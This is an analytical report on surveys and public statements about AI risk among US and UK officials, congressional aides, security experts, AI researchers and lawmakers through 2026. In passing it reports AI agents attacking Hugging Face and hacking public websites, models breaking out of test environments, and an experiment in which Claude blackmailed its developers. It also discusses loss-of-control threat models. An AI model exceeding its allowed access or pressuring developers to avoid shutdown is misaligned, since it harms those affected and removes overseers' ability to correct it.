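Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, a change of about six standard errors. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effects up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and the share who expected them to be positive fell from 37% to 22%.

It is hard to tell from these answers whether officials knew the argument that AI could escape human control. 83% expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, and 69% expected more misinformation. The outcome closest to a global catastrophe was a war between great powers, which 56% expected AI to make more likely. Someone who feared for the year 2100 could have had any of these in mind. Hatz and colleagues also did not ask about the 2023 pause letter, because it came out between their two surveys and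 they used the same questions in both.

When asked whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, 52% of the local officials said no and 30% said yes. These are self-ratings and don't measure what the officials actually knew. Most had little immediate reason to learn about AI, since 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much officials' opinions can change in a single year.

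### Congressional aides, federal policymakers and executives

In early 2026, 57% of congressional aides who answered the CNCT Capitol Pulse survey supported a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules for AI. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 37% wanted only federal regulation, the approach President Trump favoured. It also reports that support for the combination was almost identical in both parties. Congress has about 12,000 aides, with an average age of 27, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). Neither article gives the number of respondents, and the question measures policy preference rather than knowledge of risk.

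In another of HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* articles, 86% of aides thought that government rather than private industry should regulate AI, including 77% of those in Republican offices and 96% in Democratic ones. The article also gives figures of 88% for aides over 30 and 94% for younger ones, but the overall figure can't be lower than both unless aides who gave no age answered very differently. The exact percentage is therefore not believable, though a large majority is.

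*What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026), by the consultancy Penta Group, reports a survey of 2,060 people conducted between 3 February and 20 April. In it, 51% of respondents ranked AI among the three areas most in need of additional federal regulation. Cryptocurrencies came second with 34%. The 51% does not measure the views of lawmakers alone, because the sample combines policymakers and senior staff in Congress and the administration with "key opinion formers".

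This is consistent with AI's low rank among voters' concerns, because Penta asked which areas needed more regulation, not which problems matter most. Wanting regulation is also different from expecting it. In April, only 11% of the senior congressional staff surveyed by Punchbowl News thought the current Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework (5% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans), while 43% thought it was likely to pass protections for children online.

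There is less evidence about business leaders. Hatz and colleagues reviewed earlier surveys of chief executives, managers and other elites, which dealt mostly with AI's uses in business and research. Respondents hoped for efficiency and profit, and worried most about misinformation, inaccurate results and cybersecurity. Some industry leaders now take part in a regular panel with AI scientists, economists and skilled forecasters. In spring 2026, the organisers asked them about AI timelines and AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

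Searches found no recent survey that asked executives about extinction or a pause, and none that asked state legislators about either.

### What security professionals expect

The most detailed survey of people who work on national security comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 people, collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and National Security Council staff.

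The institute recruited participants through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for a questionnaire that took 30 to 50 minutes. About 32% responded, a high rate for a group that a member of the team from the Forecasting Research Institute called "very difficult to reach" (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

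However, 85% of the respondents worked on AI's risks or opportunities, and 93% had been involved in AI policy, risk or strategy. According to the foreword, the sample size was meant to prevent too much bias in either direction, but a larger sample recruited through the same contacts would have the same bias. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that they probably reached too many people who consider AI an important policy issue.

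The Future of Life Institute funded the survey and was a partner in the project. The think tank takes sole responsibility for the analysis.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When AI will match humans in all domains (AGI) | Median best guess 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035 |
| When AI will significantly surpass humans in all domains (superintelligence) | Median 2038, but 20 people said never |
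| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%, with the middle half of answers from 15% to 75% |
| Probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or more |
| Probability that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most put it below 1% |

The respondents gave loss of control a median probability of 33%, yet most put the probability of extinction below 1%. The extinction question covers a longer period, so timing can't explain the gap. Many respondents must have thought that AI could operate outside human control without killing everyone. Some may have pictured a runaway program that does limited damage, or people gradually leaving decisions to machines. The 33% is therefore not an estimate of existential risk, although a permanent loss of control could count as an existential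 catastrophe even if everyone survived.

Half of those who answered gave a probability of 33% or less that AI would operate beyond human control within ten years. The Institute for Security and Technology has also described this result incorrectly. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), says that 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that this would happen within ten years.

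When respondents ranked the three greatest threats from AI to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, the most common choice. Automated disinformation came second, at 51%, and people gradually giving up control to AI systems came joint third, at 39%. Of the 42 people who answered a separate section on cybersecurity, none was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope online, and 48% thought it depended entirely on how the system was built.

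### Whether the risk exceeds what they would accept

The press release led with the finding that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The figure is 61%, but it covers only the 56 of 111 respondents who gave a definite answer to both questions. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine put it in the same range and 22 put it lower. The 34 who put it at or above their limit are 31% of all respondents.

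Because respondents chose ranges, "at or above" also includes some who may have thought the risk acceptable. Someone who estimated the risk at 2% and would accept 4% could have chosen the 1–5% range both times. Only 45% clearly put the risk above their limit, so the report's statement that "most" put it above their own threshold is wrong. With 56 people, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

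The policy implications are also unclear. The institute asked separately how likely a catastrophe was and how much risk society should accept in return for the benefits of AI leadership. Someone might estimate the total risk at 10% but think it would be just as high if China led instead. That person would think that giving up American leadership would sacrifice its benefits without making anyone safer. To find out whether respondents wanted to slow down, the institute would have had to ask how much they thought a slowdown would reduce the risk.

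The survey's closest question to one about a pause asked about the balance between speed and safety in AI development. Of the respondents, 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. Only 12% strongly prioritised safety. These answers suggest that a pause did not have majority support among the respondents, even though they were unusually interested in AI and a campaigner for a pause paid for the survey.

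Respondents agreed more on specific limits. Nearly all (96%) said that any decision to use nuclear weapons should remain with humans, and 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. But international coordination came last when they rated ways of reducing catastrophic risk, which is consistent with wanting a treaty while doubting that it would work.

The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili was sure the summer's incidents would have changed the answers.

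### How well the security establishment understands AI

When respondents described in their own words the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, they most often said that the community underestimated how quickly AI was improving. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others complained that senior officials lacked technical knowledge and that the government could not test AI systems independently and so depended on companies' claims about their own products.

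Others disagreed that the establishment was too relaxed. Some said leaders overestimated what current AI could do and underestimated how hard it was to fit it into military equipment. One thought leadership "has focused too much on the risk" and that this limited innovation.

The question assumed a gap, so it could not show how many respondents thought the community understood AI well. The criticism also comes from specialists, who in any field tend to notice what their colleagues don't know. The criticism would be more convincing if someone had tested officials, for example by asking them what the latest models can do or why an AI system might resist being switched off.

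The survey asked the specialists for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of AGI arriving. Seventeen of the 111 gave years in an impossible order, such as an earlier year for a 50% chance than for a 10% chance, and two more gave them exactly in reverse. Some may have misread the instructions, but the mistakes are a reason not to rely heavily on the probabilities in the rest of the survey.

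### What AI researchers think about extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The survey asked about extinction in several ways. In the version that Kestin and Soares later adapted, 1,321 respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median estimate was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures.

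*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than respondents had estimated in 2022. The security professionals' best guess for AGI was 2032. The two groups were surveyed more than two years apart and asked about different milestones, so the gap doesn't show that security professionals expect faster progress than AI researchers do.

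Only about 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers contacted took part. Critics suspect that people worried about extinction were more likely to reply, which would inflate the estimates. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that respondents were paid. She adds that about 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit when extinction came up.

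Her strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%. People who have thought so little about a subject are unlikely to have joined a survey because of it, so the 5% is probably not the result of worried people choosing to take part.

The 85% who did not reply may still differ from respondents in ways unrelated to enthusiasm. The median of 5% among people who had hardly thought about the issue could also have another explanation, since 5% is a convenient answer for someone who considers an event unlikely but doesn't want to rule it out. If the true view of many researchers is closer to one in a thousand, the survey would exaggerate their concern even if everyone had replied.

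No newer survey of researchers clearly replaces this one, so the best large-sample estimate of their views on extinction is three years old. AI Impacts reports that O'Donovan and colleagues questioned 53% more people in a 2025 study, but only 4% of those they approached responded. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but searches found no published results.

### Whether sceptical researchers know the arguments

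Experts in building AI aren't necessarily familiar with research on controlling it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this with 111 AI professionals and graduate students. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied. Respondents rated how well they knew four AI safety ideas, from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

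| Idea | Never heard of it or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem: making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI that becomes more capable than humans | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence: the tendency of AI with different goals to pursue the same subgoals | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: building AI to do what a wiser, better-informed humanity would want | 77% | 8% |

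Instrumental convergence is the most important of these for the argument that AI could escape control. Being switched off would make a system less likely to achieve almost any goal, so the system has a reason to prevent it, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. 21% of the experts knew the idea well or fairly well. Some of the 63% had heard of it too, so the abstract is wrong to say that only 21% had "heard of" it.

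Vocabulary is also an imperfect test of understanding. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so some evidently accepted the conclusion without knowing its name. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with specialised terms outside safety. Around four in ten had at most heard of Markov random fields or empirical risk minimization, two established ideas in machine learning.

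People who knew the safety terms tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The correlation is too weak to support much of that claim. Knowledge of instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so differences in familiarity could account for only about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Some of that 5% may be due to the safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms because of their work. Many of them probably chose that work because they were already worried. Apparently only about seven safety researchers rated the statements, since their average scores all match whole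 numbers divided by seven.

Worry could also lead researchers to learn more about AI safety, or another belief could lead to both. A researcher who expects AGI soon, for example, will probably take the danger more seriously and read more of the literature. In Field's survey, 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Learning safety terms would not settle these disagreements about the technology.

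A short experiment in the same survey came closer to testing cause and effect. Field randomly assigned participants to read a passage by the AI scientist Stuart Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the unfamiliarity explanation, because only 87 people continued past the reading (about 22 per passage) and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading also can't replace knowledge of a whole field.

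AI Impacts' much larger survey provides better evidence. Researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of the risk as their colleagues. If ignorance of the arguments were the main reason for low estimates, their median should have been lower. Thinking about the subject isn't the same as knowing the safety literature, but the result suggests that unfamiliarity is more likely to accompany scepticism than to explain much of it.

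Some sceptics in Field's survey also raised real objections. They thought that present methods would never lead to AGI, that companies misusing AI were a more urgent danger, or that forecasters were extrapolating trends without good reason. Explaining instrumental convergence to them would not answer these objections.

Leading researchers also disagree about the effects of automating AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know more about their companies' unreleased systems, but they also work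 where people expect and depend on rapid progress.

Support for a pause is separate from concern about AI risk. Respondents to Field's 2025 survey were asked when people should build AGI, with answers ranging from never to as fast as possible. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while the other groups were divided. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many who shared this view must have disagreed about how fast to build AGI.

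## What lawmakers say in public and in private briefings

Few lawmakers answer questionnaires, but most give speeches, question witnesses and post online, and campaigners who brief them privately sometimes publish their notes. Until early 2026, these public statements and notes suggested that only a small minority of American and British lawmakers had thought much about AI surpassing humans or escaping human control. Far more have spoken about it since September 2026, though it is harder to tell how many understand it.

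### A count of what members of Congress have said

In January 2026, an independent researcher published an analysis of what every sitting member of Congress had said publicly about AI. The analysis cost a few hundred dollars to run and used two language models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for the statements, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how much they focused on competition with China. The researcher then compared these scores with a rating of how liberal or conservative each member was.

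Claude found no substantial quotes on AI from 151 members, about 28% of Congress. The published list of members who seemed to take AGI seriously has only 21 names, split almost evenly between the parties. But the researcher's notes on each person show that Democrats and Republicans mostly drew different conclusions.

| Main concern of the members who took AGI seriously | Democrats and Bernie Sanders | Republicans |
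|---|---|---|
| Clearly or mostly concerned about safety | 9 | 2 |
| Somewhat or possibly concerned about safety | 1 | 2 |
| Mainly concerned about losing the race with China | 1 | 6 |

China also dominated what the rest of Congress said about AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, a member who never mentioned China scored 0, one who cited it among other considerations scored 50, and one who cited it as the only consideration and worried about a race scored 100. A score of 50 is hard to interpret because a member who wanted a treaty with China could get it, and so could one who wanted to beat China.

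The standard for counting a lawmaker as taking AGI seriously was also uneven. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, made the list for saying that AI would probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies, a view someone could hold without knowing about AGI. Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, made it for recording a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone.

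Members who have said nothing about AI may still know about it. Someone who works on farm policy, for example, may have read a lot about AI but had no occasion to discuss it. If the 151 silent members took AGI seriously at the same rate as the others (21 out of 384), about eight of them would do so. That would bring the total to only around 5% of Congress, so silence alone probably does not explain the low count.

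Mistakes by the models could matter more. The researcher checked many of the quotes and found very few errors, then looked at some of GPT-4o's scores and thought they were reasonable but noisy. These checks show that the quotes were mostly genuine, but not how many relevant statements Claude missed or how many members GPT-4o scored just below the cutoff.

A House committee hearing on China in late June 2025 suggests that the list missed some people. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* names seven members who asked about advanced AI or proposed ways to make it safer, and only three of them are among the 21. The other four include Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, who said that anybody who felt no urgency about the issue was "not paying attention", and Neal Dunn of Florida, who brought up an experiment in which Claude blackmailed its developers.

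Some of these questions are weak evidence that the lawmakers asking them understand the technology, though Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, wrote that they seemed to. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a country might lose control of a superintelligence, but she began by citing what a witness, Mark Beall, had just told the committee. Aides also draft many of the members' questions. A good question shows that the member or an aide has come across the idea, but the member may not be able to explain it a week later.

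Three of the members most concerned about safety had some technical background. Bill Foster of Illinois had applied neural networks to particle physics in the 1990s, Ted Lieu of California had a computer science degree, and Don Beyer of Virginia was studying for a master's degree in machine learning at 75. The researcher took this to mean that those who know the technology fear it. To support that, the researcher would also have to count technically trained members who were not worried. There may well be some, since most AI researchers think good outcomes from very advanced AI are more likely than bad ones.

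### What British lawmakers knew when campaigners met them

Private meetings can reach lawmakers who have said nothing in public. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians for ControlAI, the group that commissioned the YouGov polls on banning superintelligence. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons (MPs), about as many were in the House of Lords, and the rest were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

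García Martínez judged that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had occasionally used ChatGPT for simple tasks, such as help with a speech, but knew little else about AI. Their staff knew slightly more. One staffer said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". A parliamentarian thought that if a company were building a dangerous system, its board would stop it. Others assumed that an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers.

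The 80% to 85% figure is one person's impression from conversation. It describes familiarity with AI in general, so even fewer may have known the argument about losing control. The main reason lawmakers knew little about AI seems to have been lack of time. An MP typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords had none.

A few reports from Washington describe similar gaps in knowledge. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez quotes an American advocate who met a member of Congress in February 2025. The member did not know that people can't simply read how a language model works. In April 2025, the director of a member's district office asked the same advocate for material explaining what a data centre was. Advocates are more likely to retell surprising meetings than ordinary ones,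 so we can't tell from these stories how common such ignorance was.

ControlAI ended its briefings by asking lawmakers to support a public statement, and one in three of those briefed by May 2025 agreed. By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 first briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staff alone, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement.

### What a signature shows

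The ControlAI statement first accurately reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and AI company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then praises specialised AI for science and medicine, asserts that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. It does not ask for a pause or a ban. ControlAI later raised with supporters the case for prohibiting superintelligence.

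Signing still carried some political risk. When ControlAI first showed the text to staffers and MPs, they said nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". García Martínez considers a public stance a verifiable sign that lawmakers understand the issue and care about it. A signature does show that lawmakers were willing to be associated with the warning, but they can also sign because a trusted colleague did, because constituents wrote to them, or because they want AI regulated for some other reason.

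Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign there, called superintelligence an existential risk, but she also complained that Britain was falling behind in AI development and relied entirely on American and Chinese models (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). For her, success would include serious investment in British AI. Another signatory could sign the same text while sharing only her concern about Britain falling behind.

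Signatures also became easier to collect for reasons unrelated to the briefings. García Martínez reports that the first few were the hardest to get, and that after 40 or 50, existing supporters began introducing their colleagues. Lawmakers found it easier to join once they saw familiar names on the list, so a late signature is weaker evidence of personal conviction than an early one.

### How far to trust the campaign's figures

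The one-in-three rate leaves out everyone who declined or ignored the invitation. ControlAI started with parliamentarians known to be interested in AI and later wrote to others without an introduction. People who accept a 45-minute briefing on the dangers of AI are probably more open to the message than their colleagues, so the rate is probably too high for Parliament as a whole. The familiarity figure could be too high or too low, since curious people may know more than average but experts may see no need for a basic briefing.

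There was also no comparison group of parliamentarians who received the statement without a briefing. Some people signed without a meeting, so part of the support would have come anyway.

García Martínez was not neutral either. She was judging the success of her own meetings, and lawmakers' low familiarity with the subject strengthens the case for more briefings. She does warn that politicians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so she looks at what they do afterwards.

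An assessment published on the Effective Altruism Forum has similar problems. Its writers, lgonza and a co-author, belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They disclosed these ties and said that ControlAI could comment on their draft. Much of their data also came from ControlAI.

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI counted 125 signatories to its campaign, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. It had held a little over 160 meetings by then, and reported that about 48.5% of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting went on to sign. If each meeting had been with one such politician, that rate would give about 78 signatures, leaving nearly 50 from people who signed by some other route. The true number depends on how often several politicians attended one meeting.

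lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient. The comparison looks less favourable when it is limited to MPs, who have more power than members of the Lords. The assessment says ControlAI's Westminster supporters were almost equally divided between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs.

| Campaign and aim | MPs who signed | Period | MPs per year |
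|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, regulation of the most powerful AI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour, climate and nature law | 192 | about 5.5 years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge, referendum on EU membership | 87 | about 12 months | about 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 |

On this measure, ControlAI was as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. It had only about three people briefing British politicians and no contacts in Parliament when it started, and hardly any politicians had heard of its subject. The Big Ask had a far larger staff and asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. ControlAI's 16 months are counted from December 2024. Counting from its first briefings in September 2024 would lower its rate to about 28 MPs a year.

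The signature counts don't support García Martínez's February 2026 claim that the message was spreading "faster and faster". ControlAI had passed 100 supporters by around December 2025, after at least a year of work, or about seven or eight a month counting from late 2024. It gained about 25 more by early May, or roughly five a month. The slowdown may be because the people easiest to persuade had already signed, or because ControlAI was spending more of its time on other work.

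Some supporters went on to act. MPs called for a prohibition on superintelligence in debates in December 2025, and the House of Lords debated an international moratorium in January. On 18 March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of the campaign, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. ControlAI helped draft the text, so the amendment doesn't show how much the sponsors knew on their own.

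### An April discussion and the September warnings

By April 2026, members of Congress were discussing the dangers of AI more openly, but many they raised had nothing to do with an AI takeover. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee's roundtable with company executives and academics on 16 April. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Other members asked about fake pornography, government workers who share sensitive data with chatbots, and the energy that AI uses. One feared that military AI would refuse to kill on moral grounds. Rep. Burlison compared a company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how to attract AI firms to congressional districts.

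Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on Tuesday, September 8, writing that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. By that Friday, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

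That is probably more members in three days than the January analysis had found in all of members' earlier public statements. But the two counts measure different things. A member who calls for action after a week of headlines has heard of the warning but may have no view on whether AGI is near. For example, Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on the very broad topic of AI and the future of the United States.

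Some members knew the claim and rejected it. A senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually lost credibility. The same lawmaker favoured a special committee on AI because it would be "a waste" to have staff learn the subject in depth when others could do it. House Speaker Mike Johnson also called fears of extinction overstated, and ruled out a moratorium because the country would lose its edge over China (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Both opinions would score as low concern, although both lawmakers had plainly encountered the argument.

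Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that AI companies and researchers had been telling him about the existential threat for years. He was not sure everyone in Congress had heard the same, and he described himself as "far from an expert". Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Solender that regulating AI was "so straightforward" compared with fixing the national debt. Few people who have studied how to verify a slowdown across rival companies and countries would agree.

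The alarm did not become a shared priority in Congress. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that their party's weekly lunch on 15 September had not covered AI regulation in depth. Gold and Wu (2026) pointed out in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that company heads now seemed to agree on regulation while lawmakers did not. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

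Individual members cooperated more. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Their letter cited the agents that had hacked public websites as proof that AI could cause havoc online, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Someone could find that argument convincing and still doubt that AI will ever threaten humanity.

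### Three federal proposals and their sponsors

By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main differences |
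|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations check models, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators work inside companies, and models must meet government safety standards |

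Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the speed of development. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. As Hashim and colleagues note, the centre could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. But most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

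*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) includes explanations from the three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs said that no industry should police itself and mentioned models that had broken out of test environments. Maloy wanted companies to show that they had "done their homework" before a wide release, and stressed that Utah could set its own safeguards. Beyer cited recent incidents and experts' warnings. None of them mentioned extinction or a slowdown in the announcement, and their explanations don't show that they want to slow AI down because they fear losing control of it.

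Beyer's earlier statements are better evidence of what he thinks than the announcement is. Long before the bill, he argued that Congress could not ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of AI ending humanity. The announcement leaves open whether Maloy is deeply concerned about superintelligence, simply believes in product testing, or holds a view somewhere in between.

The FRONTIER Act shows how sponsors can support one bill for different reasons. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original version on 23 July with five cosponsors, including Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that he wanted to protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules. The bill would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, which put off some Democrats and safety advocates.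 Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Some supporters of the original may have cared more about blocking state laws than about preventing catastrophes.

### Burnham's change of position

The clearest change in Britain came from the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who told the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees, on 30 November 2026 that humans had to remain in control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports his warning that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. He proposed an international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use.

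Burnham attributed his concern about AI to the government's AI Security Institute, other leaders and talks with AI companies, including Anthropic, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He read out parts of a letter from the institute, which had concluded that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it but stressed that it was "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham's office used stronger language, writing of a "dangerous tipping point".

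Judging ControlAI's campaign depends partly on why Burnham became concerned. lgonza and the co-author report that ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, before Burnham took over, and pressure from MPs may have helped to put the subject on his agenda. But he attributed his concern to official advice and warnings from the industry. His office also announced an amendment to the cybersecurity bill that Sobel had tried to change, but the amendment concerned protection for government services, and the announcement did not mention a power to shut down AI.

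His office also did not mention extinction, a pause or a ban on superintelligence. Almost anyone can agree that humans should stay in control of AI, including people who think this requires no slowdown. The MPs who questioned him had looked into the subject in more depth than most of those in the 2025 briefings. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP whose committee had published a report on AI safety two weeks earlier, asked about companies that use AI to improve AI without humans involved, and said this created a new risk of loss of control.

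### How dated the earlier findings are

The January count of about 20 members of Congress is almost certainly too low for December 2026. The September warnings alone drew comments from dozens of members, and Sanders has since told CNN that senators were "beginning to wake up", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Sanders is campaigning for a pause, so he has reason to sound encouraging, but the three bills also show that many congressional offices have worked on the subject in detail.

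The finding that awareness did not follow party may still hold. Democrats made most of the calls for action in September, but Republicans who dismissed the warnings had heard them too. The parties now differ more visibly in what they want to do. Lawmakers also still focus on China, which Johnson cited in rejecting a moratorium.

The estimate that 80% to 85% of British parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI is at least 18 months old and predates the hack of Hugging Face. Committee chairs and active campaigners have clearly learned more since. But ordinary MPs have no more staff than before, and much of what they know may still come from headlines.

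Repeating the American analysis would cost about $300. It would need to use the same models and instructions, because a newer model might find more old quotes and make it appear that awareness in Congress had grown. It should also separate statements made before and after 8 September, to show how many members kept talking about the risk after news coverage declined.

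## The communities that took up AI risk first

A few small, closely linked communities were discussing the loss of control of AI years before lawmakers did. The rationalist community formed around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, which opened in 2009. Its members try to reason more accurately, and many came to think that superintelligence could be disastrous. Effective altruists took up the subject in the 2010s and paid for much of the early research, and a minority of AI researchers joined them. People from these circles now work at safety organisations, AI companies and policy institutes. Surveys and interviews show that not everyone in these circles both fears extinction and wants a pause, and that some people who want a pause think differently from them.

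### Who belongs to them

Neither community has a membership list, so their surveys cover only people who see the announcement and choose to respond. The unofficial LessWrong survey that opened in December 2024 got 279 responses in 33 days, compared with 558 the year before and 3,083 in 2016. The organiser had put less effort into publicity, so the drop doesn't show that the community shrank. The 2024 effective altruism survey got 2,078 responses.

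| | LessWrong survey | Effective altruism survey |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 31 | 31 |
| Men | 81% | 69% |
| Women | 12% | 26% |
| Education | 70% have at least a bachelor's degree | Of those who named a university, almost 80% attended one of the world's top 200 |
| Politics | 36% liberal, 28% libertarian, 18% social democrat, 5% conservative | 70% left of centre, 12% centre, 7% libertarian, 5% right of centre |
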